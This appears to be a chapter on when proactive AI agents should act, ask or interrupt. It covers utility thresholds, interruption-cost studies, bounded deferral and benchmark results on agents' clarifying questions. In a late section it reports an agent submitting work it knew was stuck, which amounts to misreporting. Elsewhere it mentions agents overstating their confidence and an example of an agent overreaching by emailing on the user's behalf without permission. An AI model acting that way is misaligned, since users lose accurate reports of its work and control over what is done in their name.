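With these costs, the robot should ask if its diagnosis has less than about a 59% chance of being right. At 40%, acting costs 7.0 on average and asking costs 5.4. If a question costs 6, the threshold drops to 24%. If it costs 10, the robot should never ask, even when its diagnosis is almost certainly wrong. This is correct if interrupting a person is as bad as a botched repair. If somebody chose 10 only to stop the robot from pestering people, the robot will also go ahead with repairs that will probably fail.

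### Who sets the utilities

LookOut came with default utilities, which users could change. They could also skip the utilities and directly set the two thresholds for asking and acting.

Designers who can't say whether an unwanted calendar entry is worth 0.1 or 0.2 can instead pick a probability threshold for acting that seems to work. Horvitz accepts this, but points out that a threshold chosen directly still implies assumptions about utility. A developer who picks 50% because it sounds neutral has assumed that an unwanted action does exactly as much harm as a wanted one does good. That assumption may be reasonable for a calendar entry, but it is hard to defend for a payment.

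Working backwards from the threshold gives only a ratio of losses to gains, and many sets of utilities fit the same ratio. An agent that has only the threshold therefore can't recalculate it, as an agent with explicit utilities can, when the user is in a hurry or an action can't be undone.

A language model also behaves as if it had utilities when nobody has given it any. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight models make predictions from real data, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan. They told each model how accurate such predictions were and let it either go ahead or pass the decision to a person. For each model, they calculated the accuracy at which it would pass half of its decisions to a person.

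The accuracy at which a model would ask half the time was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same company. By the paper's formula, GPT-5-mini treated an error as about twice as bad as a question, and GPT-5-nano as about eleven times as bad. For two other models the figure was above 100%, meaning they would ask more than half the time even if they were always right. A developer who replaces one model with another may therefore unintentionally change how the agent weighs errors against questions.

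Telling the model the costs has worked unevenly as a fix. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told Qwen3.5-9B that an error cost four times as much as a question, its share of correct choices rose only from 62% to 64%. It reached 79% when the model could also reason at length first. Training the model to write out the cost calculation raised it to nearly 100%, but only when the prompt stated how accurate the prediction was.

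Wang and colleagues varied the stated penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points, but the ten models they tested still answered almost every question. Pathak and Krishna tested six small models, which did not change how often they asked questions when the penalty for asking changed. The models in both studies were small or older, and stronger ones may do better.

A safer method is to have the model estimate the probability and let ordinary code apply the rule. Wang and colleagues did this afterwards with the models' own stated confidence, and it improved every model's score on a set of very hard questions. GPT-5-nano's score rose from −0.69 to just below 0, the score a model gets if it never answers. This suggests that the rule helped mainly by getting the model to answer less often.

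Code can apply the utilities consistently, but somebody still has to choose them. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, built a controller that chooses between asking the user, searching for information, acting reversibly and committing irreversibly. To train it, they copied a simulated environment at 1,036 decision points, tried each option, and recorded whether the task succeeded, how much interaction it took, and whether the agent took an irreversible action without the required authorization. But the controller scores each option as success minus weighted penalties for interaction and risk, and the researchers set those weights in advance.

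In a commercial product, the company usually decides how much weight each outcome gets. A company that takes a share of each purchase, as Meta plans to do with Muse, has a reason to give unwanted purchases little weight.

### Several possible actions and the limits of a fixed threshold

Real agents have more than three options. Each extra option adds a line to the graph, and the best option at any p is the one whose line is highest there. Suppose the agent can also make a suggestion by showing the user a finished calendar entry to accept or ignore. The suggestion is worth 0.9 if the user wants the entry and 0.6 if not. The agent then waits when p is below 0.375, asks when it is between 0.375 and 0.50, suggests when it is between 0.50 and about 0.83, and acts when it is higher. If an option's line is never the highest, the agent never chooses that option, as happened with asking when the user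 was concentrating.

Tang and colleagues prove that thresholds like these work under a condition on how the options are ordered, for example from least to most intrusive. If each option's utility is linear in p, with a slope at least as large as the previous option's, then a rising p can only move the agent forward through the order. In the example, the slopes are −0.7 for waiting, 0.1 for asking, 0.3 for suggesting and 0.9 for acting, so the condition holds.

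The proof assumes that everything except p, the probability of need, stays the same. Tang and colleagues conclude that, in general, a fixed threshold on p is guaranteed to be optimal only if the advantage of stepping in over staying silent grows steadily with p. Other features of the action, such as its quality and risk, must also either be constant or be averaged correctly into the utilities.

The quality of an agent's action is rarely constant. Suppose the friend wrote "same time as usual", and the agent guesses the hour correctly half the time. A wanted entry is worth 1.0 at the right hour and 0.2 at the wrong one, or 0.6 on average. The expected utility of acting is then 0.1 + 0.5p, which never exceeds 0.6, while asking is always worth at least 0.7. Even if the agent is certain that the user wants the entry, it should ask about the hour, whereas an agent with a fixed threshold of 75%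 would guess.

The advantage of stepping in can also shrink as p rises. If the user has just opened the calendar to Tuesday, they almost certainly want the entry but are about to make it themselves. Adding it for them would save a few seconds and might create a duplicate.

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, measured a similar gap between needing help and benefiting from it, in AI agents rather than people. They took 1,864 attempts at tasks such as online shopping, tried each of four kinds of correction at every step except the last, and let each attempt run to the end. The signals that best predicted which attempts would fail were not the ones that best showed where a correction would help.

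Every kind of correction also lowered scores when it was made at a random point in an attempt that would have succeeded anyway, by as much as 0.32 out of 1 on average. Li and colleagues then trained a monitor to predict how much an intervention would improve the result, and limited how often it could disturb attempts that were going well. The monitor raised scores by an average of 7.8 points out of 100. This suggests that an agent helping a person should learn how much difference its help makes, as well as how likely the person is to need it.

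Utilities also change over time. The lunch example treats waiting as a final decision, but Tang and colleagues include the chance to step in later in the value of waiting. If a second chance in an hour raised the value of waiting from 0.3 to 0.6 when the user wants the entry, the threshold for asking would rise from p = 0.375 to p = 0.60.

### Errors in the probability

The rule treats p as correct. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant error in the estimate of p shifts the effective threshold by the same amount. If the agent overestimates p by 0.15, a threshold of 0.75 is effectively 0.60.

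The harm from overestimating p depends on the stakes. In the original example, at a true p of 0.60, acting is worth 0.64 and asking 0.76, so acting instead of asking loses 0.12 in expected utility. When the action can't be undone, the same overestimate lowers the true p at which the agent acts from 0.93 to 0.78. At 0.78, acting is worth 0.34 and asking about 0.78, so the loss is nearly four times as large. A high threshold therefore protects less than it appears to if the agent is overconfident.

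Agents are often overconfident about their own work. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents predicted a 77% chance of success at tasks where they succeeded 22% of the time. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents' stated confidence was too high but still useful for ranking cases by likelihood of success. Developers would have to correct that confidence against real outcomes before using it as a probability. Both papers concern success at a task, so they don't show that agents are equally overconfident about what users want.

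*PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests a version of Horvitz's rule on unrequested help. It separates the probability that the user needs help from the probability that the user would accept the offer. The agent speaks only if the probability of acceptance meets a threshold, which falls as the probability of need rises. If a false alarm and a missed need are equally bad, the threshold is 53% when the need is 90% likely and 83% when it is 20% likely.

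On ProactiveBench, the benchmark of recorded computer use, the rule did worse than a fixed threshold of 50% when it relied on an untrained model's probabilities. Fu and colleagues scored each method by F1, which combines the share of needs detected with the share of offers that were right. The fixed threshold scored 80.7, a threshold based only on costs scored 46.8, and one that also used the probability of need scored 70.3. The full method reached 86.6 after the researchers trained the model to estimate both probabilities and then recalibrated it.

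Fu and colleagues attribute the poor results to miscalibration, but that is probably only part of the explanation. F1 doesn't account for the penalties the designer chose, so a threshold based on them can score lower even when it works as intended. Recalibrating the trained model raised its score only from 85.1 to 86.6, so most of the improvement must have come from elsewhere, probably the training. A developer without reliable probabilities may still do better with a simple threshold.

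### Rare large harms and outcomes nobody listed

Some actions nearly always go well but occasionally go terribly. Suppose the agent is certain that its user wants a bill paid, but there is a small chance that the bill is fraudulent and paying it would empty the account, an outcome worth −500. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, paying is worth about 0.95, which is better than asking at 0.8. If it is 1 in 1,000, paying is worth about 0.50, and the agent should ask. The decision depends on which of these tiny probabilities is right, and neither the agent nor its designer is likely to know.

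Learning from experience may not solve this. Liu and colleagues trained their controller partly by comparing pairs of options, using a single trial of each. They prove that such training can favor the option that wins more often over the one with the higher expected utility. For example, it could favor an action that is slightly better nineteen times out of twenty but ruinous the other time.

Tang and colleagues propose a separate limit for such cases. Before comparing utilities, the agent discards any action whose chance of causing a severe loss exceeds a set maximum, along with any action the user has not authorized (discussed in a later section). This prevents a large expected benefit from outweighing an unacceptable risk. The agent still has to estimate the chance of severe loss, so the limit works best when designers apply it to whole types of action, such as payments to new recipients,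 instead of relying on the agent to make a new estimate each time.

An agent cannot estimate the probability of an outcome missing from its description of the task. *Knowing Isn’t Understanding*, a position paper, objects that current proactive agents choose among actions within an assumed description. Their confidence can be well calibrated even if that description omits what matters most. Suppose the friend who proposed lunch works for a competitor and wants to offer the user a job, and the user's manager can see the calendar. An agent that considers only whether the user wants a reminder may correctly predict that they do, but still expose the secret by adding one to the calendar.

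The paper reports no experiment, and every decision method has this problem to some extent. The problem is still a reason to be careful with a high p, which measures how sure the agent is about the question it considered. If the agent asks a person, they can point out that it was the wrong question.

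## Interruption cost and the choice of moment

In the lunch example, breaking a concentrating user's train of thought lowered the value of a question by 0.2, a number chosen only for illustration. In a real interruption, the user spends time dealing with the message and then more time getting back into the work (the resumption lag). The interruption may also cause mistakes, stress or annoyance. All of these make up the interruption cost, which can change within seconds, so an agent with something worth saying also has to choose when to say it.

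### What an interruption costs

*The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) measured these effects in a simulated office. Forty-eight people, mostly German university students, played a personnel manager back from holiday, and each answered three sets of 12 emails. During two of the sets, a "supervisor" in another room interrupted them about every two minutes by telephone or instant message. The supervisor's questions were about personnel matters in one set, such as how many employees were in the department that day, and unrelated to the job in the other, such as how many hot dogs to buy for 240 people.

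| | No interruptions | Questions about the job | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the emails, excluding interruptions | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Stress (1–20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (1–20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Effort (1–20) | 9.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

People finished the interrupted emails about 10% faster and made no more errors, but they felt worse. Mark and colleagues suggest that people who expect to lose time speed up to compensate. A developer who judged an agent's interruptions only by how long the user's task took would think interruptions like these were helpful. Questions about the job were about as stressful as unrelated questions about hot dogs. Each set of emails took only about 20 minutes, so the experiment can't show whether people would get used to the interruptions or become exhausted over a working day.

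Other experiments found different effects. Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, ran a controlled experiment with 50 people. Interrupted participants took up to 27% longer and had up to twice the errors and anxiety, according to a summary by Iqbal and Bailey (2010) in *Oasis*. *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (2010) found longer times but no effect on stress, nearly the reverse of the email experiment's results. The effect of an interruption probably depends too much on the task for one estimate to apply to all of them.

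The delays look much longer in real offices. In *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, Iqbal and Horvitz (2007) logged 2,267 hours of computer use by 27 Microsoft employees over two weeks. They counted an alert as the cause of a switch if the person moved to their email or messaging program within 15 seconds of it. People responded that quickly to 41% of email alerts and 71% of instant-message alerts.

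After an email alert, people took about 9.5 minutes on average to return to any program they had left. Those who responded at once then took another 16.5 minutes to get properly back to work. For instant messages, the figures were 8 and 11 minutes. In 27% of cases, people took more than two hours to resume what they had been doing.

These figures probably overstate the time lost to an alert. The study had no comparison group without alerts, and everyone the researchers interviewed said they also opened their email out of habit. Answering email is also often part of the job. A few very long absences pull up the averages; the 16.5-minute average had a standard deviation of 27 minutes.

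Staying silent also has a drawback. In a later field study, Iqbal and Horvitz (*Notifications and Awareness*, 2010) turned off people's email alerts. People preferred having the alerts, despite the disruption, to checking for new mail themselves.

### Natural breaks in a task

Some moments in a task are much better for an interruption than others. Iqbal and Bailey (2005), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments*, looked for these moments with an eye tracker. In earlier work, they had measured people's pupils, which widen with mental effort, during several computer tasks and found which boundaries between steps demanded the least and the most effort.

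Twelve people then did similar tasks while an experimenter interrupted them to have them write a title for a news article. In one task, they looked up two routes on a map, typed the distances and fares into a table, and picked the shorter route and the cheaper one. The best moment to interrupt was after they had finished the second route and before they chose. The worst was when they had a figure in their head but had not yet typed it.

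People took 2.1 seconds to resume work after an interruption at the best moments, 5.7 seconds at random moments, and 6.7 seconds at the worst. They also rated the system as more respectful when it interrupted at the best moments than at the worst (3.0 against 1.9). The difference in annoyance was smaller and could have been due to chance. A good moment was usually only a few seconds away from a bad one.

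Good timing saved about five seconds per interruption in the laboratory, while the office workers were away from their tasks for many minutes. The two studies measured different things, since laboratory participants were told to return to the task at once, whereas people at their own desks drifted into other programs. A well-timed message might still lead to a long absence from the task. In the office study, people who delayed answering an email alert often seemed to tidy up their work first, yet they were the least likely to resume it within two hours. They may have had more email to deal with, but these findings do not show that waiting for a break shortens the time away.

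In the 2005 experiment, a person chose the moments and sent the interruptions. *Oasis* does this automatically. Its developers had observers mark breaks in recordings of people programming and drawing diagrams, and trained statistical models to recognize the mouse, keyboard and window events around them. The software keeps the last 30 seconds of events and checks them every few seconds for three sizes of break:

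- A fine break is a switch between small steps, such as from editing code to compiling it.
- A medium break might be a move from one source file to another in the same project.
- A coarse break is a change of activity, such as leaving the code to use a media player.

Interrupting at a larger break disrupts the user less, but larger breaks occur less often. A program sending a message through *Oasis* specifies which size of break to wait for and the longest it can wait. It can also request the largest break likely to occur in that time. Suppose the user has just reached a medium break and the message can wait another 50 seconds. *Oasis* checks its records for how often a coarse (larger) break followed a medium one within 50 seconds. If this happened in 20 of 100 cases, *Oasis* estimates the chance at 20% and delivers the message now if that is below a set level.

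*Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2007) found that models for detecting breaks in a person's work did so reasonably well but were worse than expected at telling the sizes of the breaks apart. Messages delivered at breaks caused less frustration and got faster reactions than messages delivered immediately.

An always-on agent that wakes every half hour would almost never wake during a break that lasts a few seconds. It needs a small program on the user's computer or phone to signal when a break has begun. An agent on its own cloud computer gets no such signal unless the user agrees to share one.

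### Predicting how much an interruption would cost

Horvitz's group at Microsoft tried to estimate the cost of interruption directly. *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption* (Achloptas and Horvitz) describes how the group filmed two colleagues at work for five hours each. The colleagues watched the recordings, labeled the cost of interruption in each period as low, medium or high, and said how many dollars they would pay to avoid an interruption at each level. The group then trained a model to predict the level from the programs in use, the calendar, and the sound and video in the office.

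This gives an expected cost in dollars. Suppose the model estimates a 50% chance of a high-cost state, 30% of a medium one and 20% of a low one, and the user would pay $2.00, $0.50 and $0.10 to avoid an interruption in each. The expected cost is $1.00 + $0.15 + $0.02, or $1.17. If the user also puts a dollar value on seeing the message now, the agent can compare that value with the expected cost.

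Iqbal and Bailey objected in 2010 that nobody had yet shown that systems built this way made interruptions less disruptive. A model can reproduce the labels people give their own recordings and still choose moments when an interruption disrupts them.

LookOut, the email and calendar program, used a much simpler signal, the length of the message. Its developers recorded how long people read a message before they opened the calendar themselves, and Horvitz fitted an S-shaped curve to the data. The wait was short for brief messages, rose steeply for medium ones, and leveled off for long ones. In the sample he plots, it stayed under ten seconds. LookOut waited as long as the curve predicted before offering help. It could also learn a separate curve for each user, or the user could set a fixed delay.

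LookOut also limited how long a question stayed on the screen. If the user didn't answer in time, LookOut apologized and disappeared. It waited longer when the user was more likely to want help or when its microphone picked up a "hmmm".

Like LookOut's text classifier, the timing model was trained on what people did, which doesn't show when they would have most liked an offer. A somewhat earlier offer might save them more effort but would interrupt their reading.

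### The value of waiting

The value of waiting is what the agent gains by staying silent now while remaining able to speak later. Suppose a message is worth 10 to the user. The interruption cost is 6 now but will fall to 1 when the user reaches a break in 20 minutes. Speaking now has a net value of 10 − 6 = 4.

If the message loses 0.1 of its value each minute, waiting yields 10 − 2 − 1 = 7. The value of waiting is 3, so the agent should hold the message. If the message loses 0.4 a minute, waiting yields only 10 − 8 − 1 = 1, and the agent should interrupt immediately. The two choices are equally good at 0.25 a minute, because the message then loses 5 over the 20 minutes, the same amount that waiting for the break saves.

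Suppose that if the break doesn't come, the agent has to interrupt after 20 minutes at the full cost of 6. At the slower rate of loss, waiting is worth 7 if the break comes and 2 if it doesn't. Waiting is still better than speaking now if the chance of a break is above 40%.

Waiting may also show that the message is unnecessary. If there is a 40% chance that the user already knows what it says, and the agent will find out whether they do within the 20 minutes, the agent should wait even at the faster rate of loss. Interrupting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 6 = 0 on average, while waiting is worth 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, because the agent stays silent if it learns that the user knows.

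### Bounded deferral

An agent rarely knows when the user's next break will come, so it can use bounded deferral, which means holding a message until the user is free but delivering it after a set time limit even if they are still busy.

In *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani studied how long people stay busy. They used data from 113 Microsoft employees who had written rules defining when they were busy, based on the program in use and whether a microphone detected conversation. Over three working days, the software recorded 4,803 busy periods. They lasted 43 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 52 seconds, and most ended within one or two minutes.

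The average wait for a message that arrives while the user is busy can exceed the average busy period, because a message arriving at a random busy moment is more likely to land in a long period. Horvitz and colleagues treat these durations as an upper limit on the wait, since a message can arrive partway through a busy period, but that limit holds only for each individual period. The average remaining wait is the squared mean plus the squared standard deviation, divided by twice the mean, which comes to about 53 seconds. That is still a short delay for most messages. But a user whose rules counted only programming as busy would become "free" whenever they looked something up in a browser, even if they were concentrating just as hard.

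The researchers also used a week of email logs from two employees to calculate what bounded deferral would have done. Holding messages for up to four minutes would have cut the alerts arriving at busy times from 20 to 4 for one employee and from 80 to none for the other.

Achloptas and Horvitz work out how long the limit should be. The agent should keep waiting as long as

chance of a break per minute × cost the break would save > value the message loses per minute

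In the earlier example, delivering a message during a break saves 5. If there is a 10% chance of a break starting each minute, waiting gains about 0.5 a minute on average. The agent should therefore hold a message that loses 0.1 in value each minute and immediately deliver one that loses 0.8.

If these rates never change, a time limit is useless, because a message worth holding now will still be worth holding in an hour. A limit makes sense when the loss from waiting speeds up. Delaying a reminder about a three o'clock meeting loses almost nothing at half past two but a lot in the last few minutes, and the agent should break in when the loss reaches 0.5 a minute. It should first compare this plan with waiting for a break, however long that takes, which may still be better if the user would hardly mind missing the meeting.

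### Doing the work unseen and showing it later

In the cases so far, the agent had a finished message and only had to choose when to deliver it. An agent that can work in the background has to decide both when to do the work and when to show it.

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes interaction time, when the user is active, from sleep time, when the user is away and the agent can work without competing for computing power. In the paper's example, an agent notices at nine in the evening that a research paper lacks a summary and some supporting experiments, but the user is busy running the main experiments on the same processors. The agent waits until the processors are free overnight, runs the missing experiments, drafts the summary and shows it to the user when they return.

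Waiting for a better moment to show a result makes uncertain work much more worthwhile. Suppose a result is worth 10 points if the user wants it and nothing if they don't. Preparing it uses computing, which subtracts 0.5 points. Showing it subtracts 6 points in the evening, when the user is concentrating, or 1 point in the morning. Preparing and showing the result in the evening is worthwhile only if the user is more than 65% likely to want it. If the agent works overnight and shows the result in the morning, the threshold is 15%.

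By the morning, the agent has already used the 0.5, so it should no longer count that when making its choice. It should show the result if the chance that the user wants it is now above 10%. It may also have learned something from doing the work. If it searched overnight for a cheaper flight and found none, it can say nothing, and the attempt takes none of the user's attention.

Oh and colleagues found that people also preferred overnight help, as a later section describes. But an agent with a low threshold for starting work can produce many unwanted results. If it prepares 20 overnight, each with a 20% chance of being wanted, about 16 will be unwanted. Showing all 20 takes far more of the user's attention than showing one, so the agent should combine the best into a single message and leave out the rest. Some of the work may also be out of date by morning, for example if the user wrote the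 summary themselves before going to bed.

### Guidance while someone is working

An agent cannot put off helping someone who is halfway through assembling something. In *Great! The Next Step Is* (2026), Andrist, Bohus, Horvitz and colleagues studied a mixed-reality headset assistant that guides people through physical tasks such as making a badge or a notebook. The assistant should give each instruction as soon as the previous step is complete. A late instruction keeps the person waiting, and an early one may lead them to skip something or make a mistake.

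The team tested five models on recordings of 1,179 steps. In most tests, the software asked the model every second whether the step was complete, and moved on at the first yes. In another version, the model estimated how long the step would take, and the software asked again when that time was up. The team compared these methods with a rule that gave the next instruction after as much time as an expert had needed for the step.

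| Method | Share of the possible time saved | Steps where it spoke too early |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's time | 36% | 40% |
| Expert's time plus 10 seconds | 24% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4, camera image every second | 32% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, video every second | 45% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, estimating when to check again | 32% | 11% |

Gemini with video gave the right answer to 83% of the individual questions, the best result of any method, yet it spoke too early in nearly half of the steps. A single wrong yes can make a model speak too early. If a model wrongly answers yes 2% of the time and the software asks it 20 times before the step is complete, it has a 33% chance of speaking too early. Fewer checks reduce this risk. Requiring two or three yeses in a row also reduces it, but makes the person wait longer.

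Andrist and colleagues left out slower reasoning models and ignored the time models took to answer. Newer models may do better, but the assistant would also have to decide whether to interrupt someone who was speaking or looking elsewhere. Nobody heard the instructions, so the results don't show how people would react to them.

*FLUID* (2026), which also concerns guidance during tasks, gives each intervention a timing score. Counting each instruction only as on time or not hides how much a delay matters. The scoring period begins after the user finishes speaking or at the first sign of need, and ends when the help stops being useful. Help outside that period scores zero.

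A message in a group chat reaches everyone, so the agent has to consider that a good moment for one person may be a bad one for another. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) tests the timing of an agent's messages in group chats against the participants' own judgments.

### Why agent developers keep rediscovering the problem

*When Should the Agent Speak?* (An, 2026) surveys research on interruption and on recent AI agents, and finds that the two fields have developed "almost without citing each other." Researchers between 1999 and 2017 measured interruption costs carefully but had no capable assistant. Developers of today's capable agents consider only parts of this cost, for example by penalizing false alarms or measuring mental load.

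Research on AI agents is starting to draw on earlier studies of interruption. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) limits how much an agent may interrupt its user and cites Mark and colleagues' experiment. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) bases its theory of when agents should act partly on Horvitz's work and cites Iqbal and Bailey on the timing of notifications.

An sees evaluation as the main obstacle. Developers of health apps can learn when to send a prompt by randomly sending or withholding it at each opportunity and measuring a short-term result, such as whether the person goes for a walk. A general assistant has no agreed result to measure. Task time would be a poor measure because the people answering emails worked faster when interrupted but felt more stressed. An proposes a benchmark that counts interruption cost, but its designers would still have to decide how to weigh time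 saved against added stress.

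## Deciding when a question is worth asking

In the lunch example, asking had a fixed value of 0.8 if the user wanted the calendar entry and 0.7 if they didn't. Those numbers left out why a question helps, which is that the agent can choose better once it has the answer. The value of information measures how much better:

value of information = expected utility with the answer − expected utility without it − cost of asking

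At p = 0.6, the best choice without asking is to add the entry, which has an expected utility of 0.64. With a perfect answer, the agent would add the entry if the user wants it and leave the calendar alone if they don't. Both outcomes are worth 1.0, so the answer raises expected utility by 0.36, and the agent should ask if asking lowers utility by less than that. The earlier values of 0.8 and 0.7 imply that asking lowers utility by 0.2 or 0.3, or an expected 0.24, so asking is better than adding the entry without asking by 0.12.

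An answer helps most when the agent is almost indifferent between acting and waiting. In this example, the improvement peaks at about 0.39 when p = 0.5625, the threshold between the two. It falls to 0.14 at p = 0.2 and 0.09 at p = 0.9, because the agent would probably have chosen correctly without asking. Unreliable answers help less. If one answer in ten is wrong, the improvement at p = 0.6 falls from 0.36 to 0.28.

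An answer that can't change the agent's choice has no value of this kind. The agent gains nothing by asking whether the restaurant is Italian or Thai if the calendar entry would be the same. Even an answer that changes p may not change the choice. If the agent asks whether the friend is also a colleague, a yes might raise p to 0.7 and a no might lower it to 0.57. The agent adds the entry in both cases, so the question takes the user's attention without improving the decision. Tang and colleagues note that such a question may still be worth asking for another reason, such as politeness.

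*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used this calculation to decide when language-model agents should ask questions in four settings: the game 20 Questions, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, by up to 1.36 points of utility when the penalty for asking was high. It needs no confidence threshold, but somebody still has to set the penalty to reflect how much a question burdens the user.

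### Asking for information and asking for permission

So far, the agent was allowed to add the entry and only needed to know whether the user wanted it. In other cases, the agent has to ask for permission, which changes what it may do rather than what it believes. Tang and colleagues record permissions separately from the agent's beliefs. Any observation can change the beliefs, but only consent the system has verified can add a permission.

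As an agent becomes more confident that the user wants something done, it gains less from asking for information and more from asking for permission. Suppose it is 99% sure that the user wants the entry. If it already has permission, a perfect answer would add only 0.009, so it should go ahead without asking. If it doesn't have permission, its best option without asking is to wait, which is worth about 0.31. Asking could raise that to 1.0, a gain of about 0.69, assuming the user gives permission whenever they want the entry.

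An agent can find out what the user wants and get permission to reply with a single question, such as "Shall I accept Tuesday's lunch for you?" If it instead asks "Do you want to have lunch on Tuesday?" and the user says yes, it would overreach by emailing the friend, because the user has only said what they want.

### When to ask during a long task

An answer usually loses value as the work goes on, because the agent has already taken actions that depend on it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) sets a limit on the value that remains. If 60% of the actions so far depended on the missing information, supplying it now is worth at most 40% of what it was worth at the start, assuming the agent can't undo those actions.

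To measure the loss, they took 84 versions of tasks that were missing the goal (what to deliver), an input (which data to use), a constraint (a rule to follow) or context. They supplied the missing information in a message partway through, at points based on how many actions the model needed when it had full instructions. The models could not ask for it. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

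| Missing information | Never missing | Supplied at 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool-use tasks | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Input, tool-use tasks | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal, code repair | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Input, code repair | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| Constraint, code repair | 81% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 56% |

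On the tool-use tasks, learning the goal early nearly doubled the success rate, but most of that benefit was gone by 30% of the way through the task. Gulati and colleagues conclude that questions about inputs can wait until about halfway. The tool-use results support this only weakly, since an input supplied at 30% kept less than a quarter of the benefit it had at 10%, about the same fraction as for a goal. Supplying constraints made no difference on these tasks, because models succeeded only 12% of the time even with full instructions. The tests of missing context were too small to show a pattern.

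The paper's summary also says that clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. The code repair results contradict this, since every kind of information in the table still helped at the 90% point. The clearest support for the claim comes from late input on tool-use tasks, where the gap is about two cases out of 28. A late answer is often less useful than an early one, but an agent should rarely keep guessing just because it is late to ask.

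An agent can't ask everything at the start, because it discovers many gaps in the information it needs only by working. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this with database tasks in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description. A reasonable policy is to ask about the goal immediately and about other gaps as soon as they appear.

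When an always-on agent starts work nobody requested, it is guessing at the goal, so the most useful early question is whether the user wants the work at all. The agent can skip that question for small background tasks, such as an overnight draft, but it should ask before starting anything that takes a lot of resources or affects other people.

### Whether models ask too little or too much

The database tasks were part of a set of 300 database and programming tasks, each with three to five gaps that the model could not fill by searching or guessing. A simulated colleague answered any question aimed at a gap and called every other question irrelevant. These are the results for the database half:

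| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |

The model has to fill every gap to solve a task, so missing even a few greatly reduces how many tasks it solves. If an agent has an independent 61% chance of asking about each of four gaps, it asks about all four in about 14% of attempts. Each model had three attempts, which gives a 36% chance of success, close to Claude's 39%. On the programming tasks, no model asked about more than about 36% of the gaps or solved more than about 9% of the tasks.

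Claude did not always ask a question when it noticed a problem. In 45% of failures in one class, it recognized in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

Newer models still ask few questions. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao et al., 2026) tested nine models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on web tasks that simulated users requested in their own words. The models asked 609 questions in 3,330 runs, and only 24% of these concerned a requirement the user had left out. Some of the others may have been useful requests for confirmation. But requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting did not raise its average score on these requests, which went from 43% to 42%. In most of the runs that lost points, the model had addressed what the user asked for but got something wrong, which more questions would not necessarily fix.

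The evidence that agents ask too much is weaker. Gulati and colleagues let three models ask questions during 300 simulated office sessions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The paper calls GPT-5.2 an over-asker, although every task was missing some information, which in some tasks didn't matter. GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 3% of sessions, compared with 11% for Claude, so asking more often did not by itself produce better results. On average, both models asked their first question about halfway through the session, which was late for a question about the goal.

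Many tests also give agents no credit for asking. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), agents had to use an ambiguous request and images of what the user saw to pick an item on a website. In 69 of 78 successful runs, the agent succeeded by guessing, because at least two items still matched the request when it chose. Li and colleagues found 138 runs in which the agent correctly stopped because the user wanted a draft or a review, but the automatic checker recorded a failure. Training on scores like these would teach agents to guess and to skip requests for permission.

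Training can also reward good questions. Trinh and colleagues gave a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, 0.3 points for each question aimed at a gap and took away 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, they also rewarded it for the share of gaps it had found. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on database tasks also helped with programming. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) uses separate rewards for asking at the right time and for how much the answer helps. Without the timing reward, the model asked less often and about twice as many of its questions failed. It often answered its own question or merely restated the request.

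### When nobody answers

Agents increasingly work while nobody is watching. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that, over three months, the time its coding agent, Claude Code, worked before stopping in its longest sessions rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. An always-on agent started by a timer at 3 a.m. may have nobody to ask for hours.

A question is worth less when the user may not answer, because without a reply the agent gets only the 0.64 it could have had anyway. If the user answers half the time, the question is worth 0.18 instead of 0.36, which is less than the 0.24 penalty for asking. If the question disturbs the user whether or not they reply, the chance of a reply has to be above two-thirds for asking to be worthwhile.

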